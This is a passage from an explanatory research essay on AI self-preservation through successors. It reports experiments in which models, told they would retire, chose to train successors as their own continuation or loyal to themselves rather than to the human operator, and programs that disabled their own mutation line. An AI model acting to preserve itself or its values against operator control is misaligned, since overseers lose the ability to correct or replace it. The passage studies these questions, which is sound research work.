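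Models would also have to preserve themselves because they are coherent. In another experiment with self-replicating models, the models passed on their weights directly, and a line in the program they wrote made random changes to the copy. In 12 populations, nearly every surviving program had that line commented out, so it no longer ran and every child was identical to its parent. These programs preserved themselves without having preferences about anything. Copying a weight file preserves an incoherent model as well as a coherent one, so coherence could make a difference only when the successor is a new design.

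The system's values would also have to favor preservation. A model that consistently puts its developer's instructions first would build whatever successor the developer asked for. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) provide some evidence that a model's idea of itself matters here. They fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions.

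Each model then read that it had developed a more capable successor and would soon retire. It could train the successor as its own continuation, make it prioritize the old model's instructions, or make it follow the human operator.

| What the model identifies with | Continuation | Follows the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
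| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

These are choices in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version with only one random seed. The answers also depended heavily on the options. In another scenario, which had no option to let the operator decide, even the original models chose 98% of the time to have a successor keep their preferences rather than get different ones. In a test question from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the option to make a successor loyal to the model's own values also involves misleading the evaluators, so a model might reject it because it objects to deception, not because it is willing to let its values disappear.

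A coherent system that wanted to preserve its preferences would also need the power and skill to do it. In Harris's model, people can always withhold computing power from a design they dislike, and in practice they can also retrain it. The partial transfer of knowledge from Qwen3-0.6B-Base suggests that a model will not necessarily pass on everything it has, although that was a very small model trained on a small budget.

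Hao and Ho did not measure whether more coherent models were more likely to preserve themselves. They plan to release their fine-tuned models, so other researchers could run the value ladders on them and compare the scores with the successors each model chose. A stricter experiment would train models to differ in coherence while keeping their values and their idea of themselves the same, then let them write the training data for real successors.
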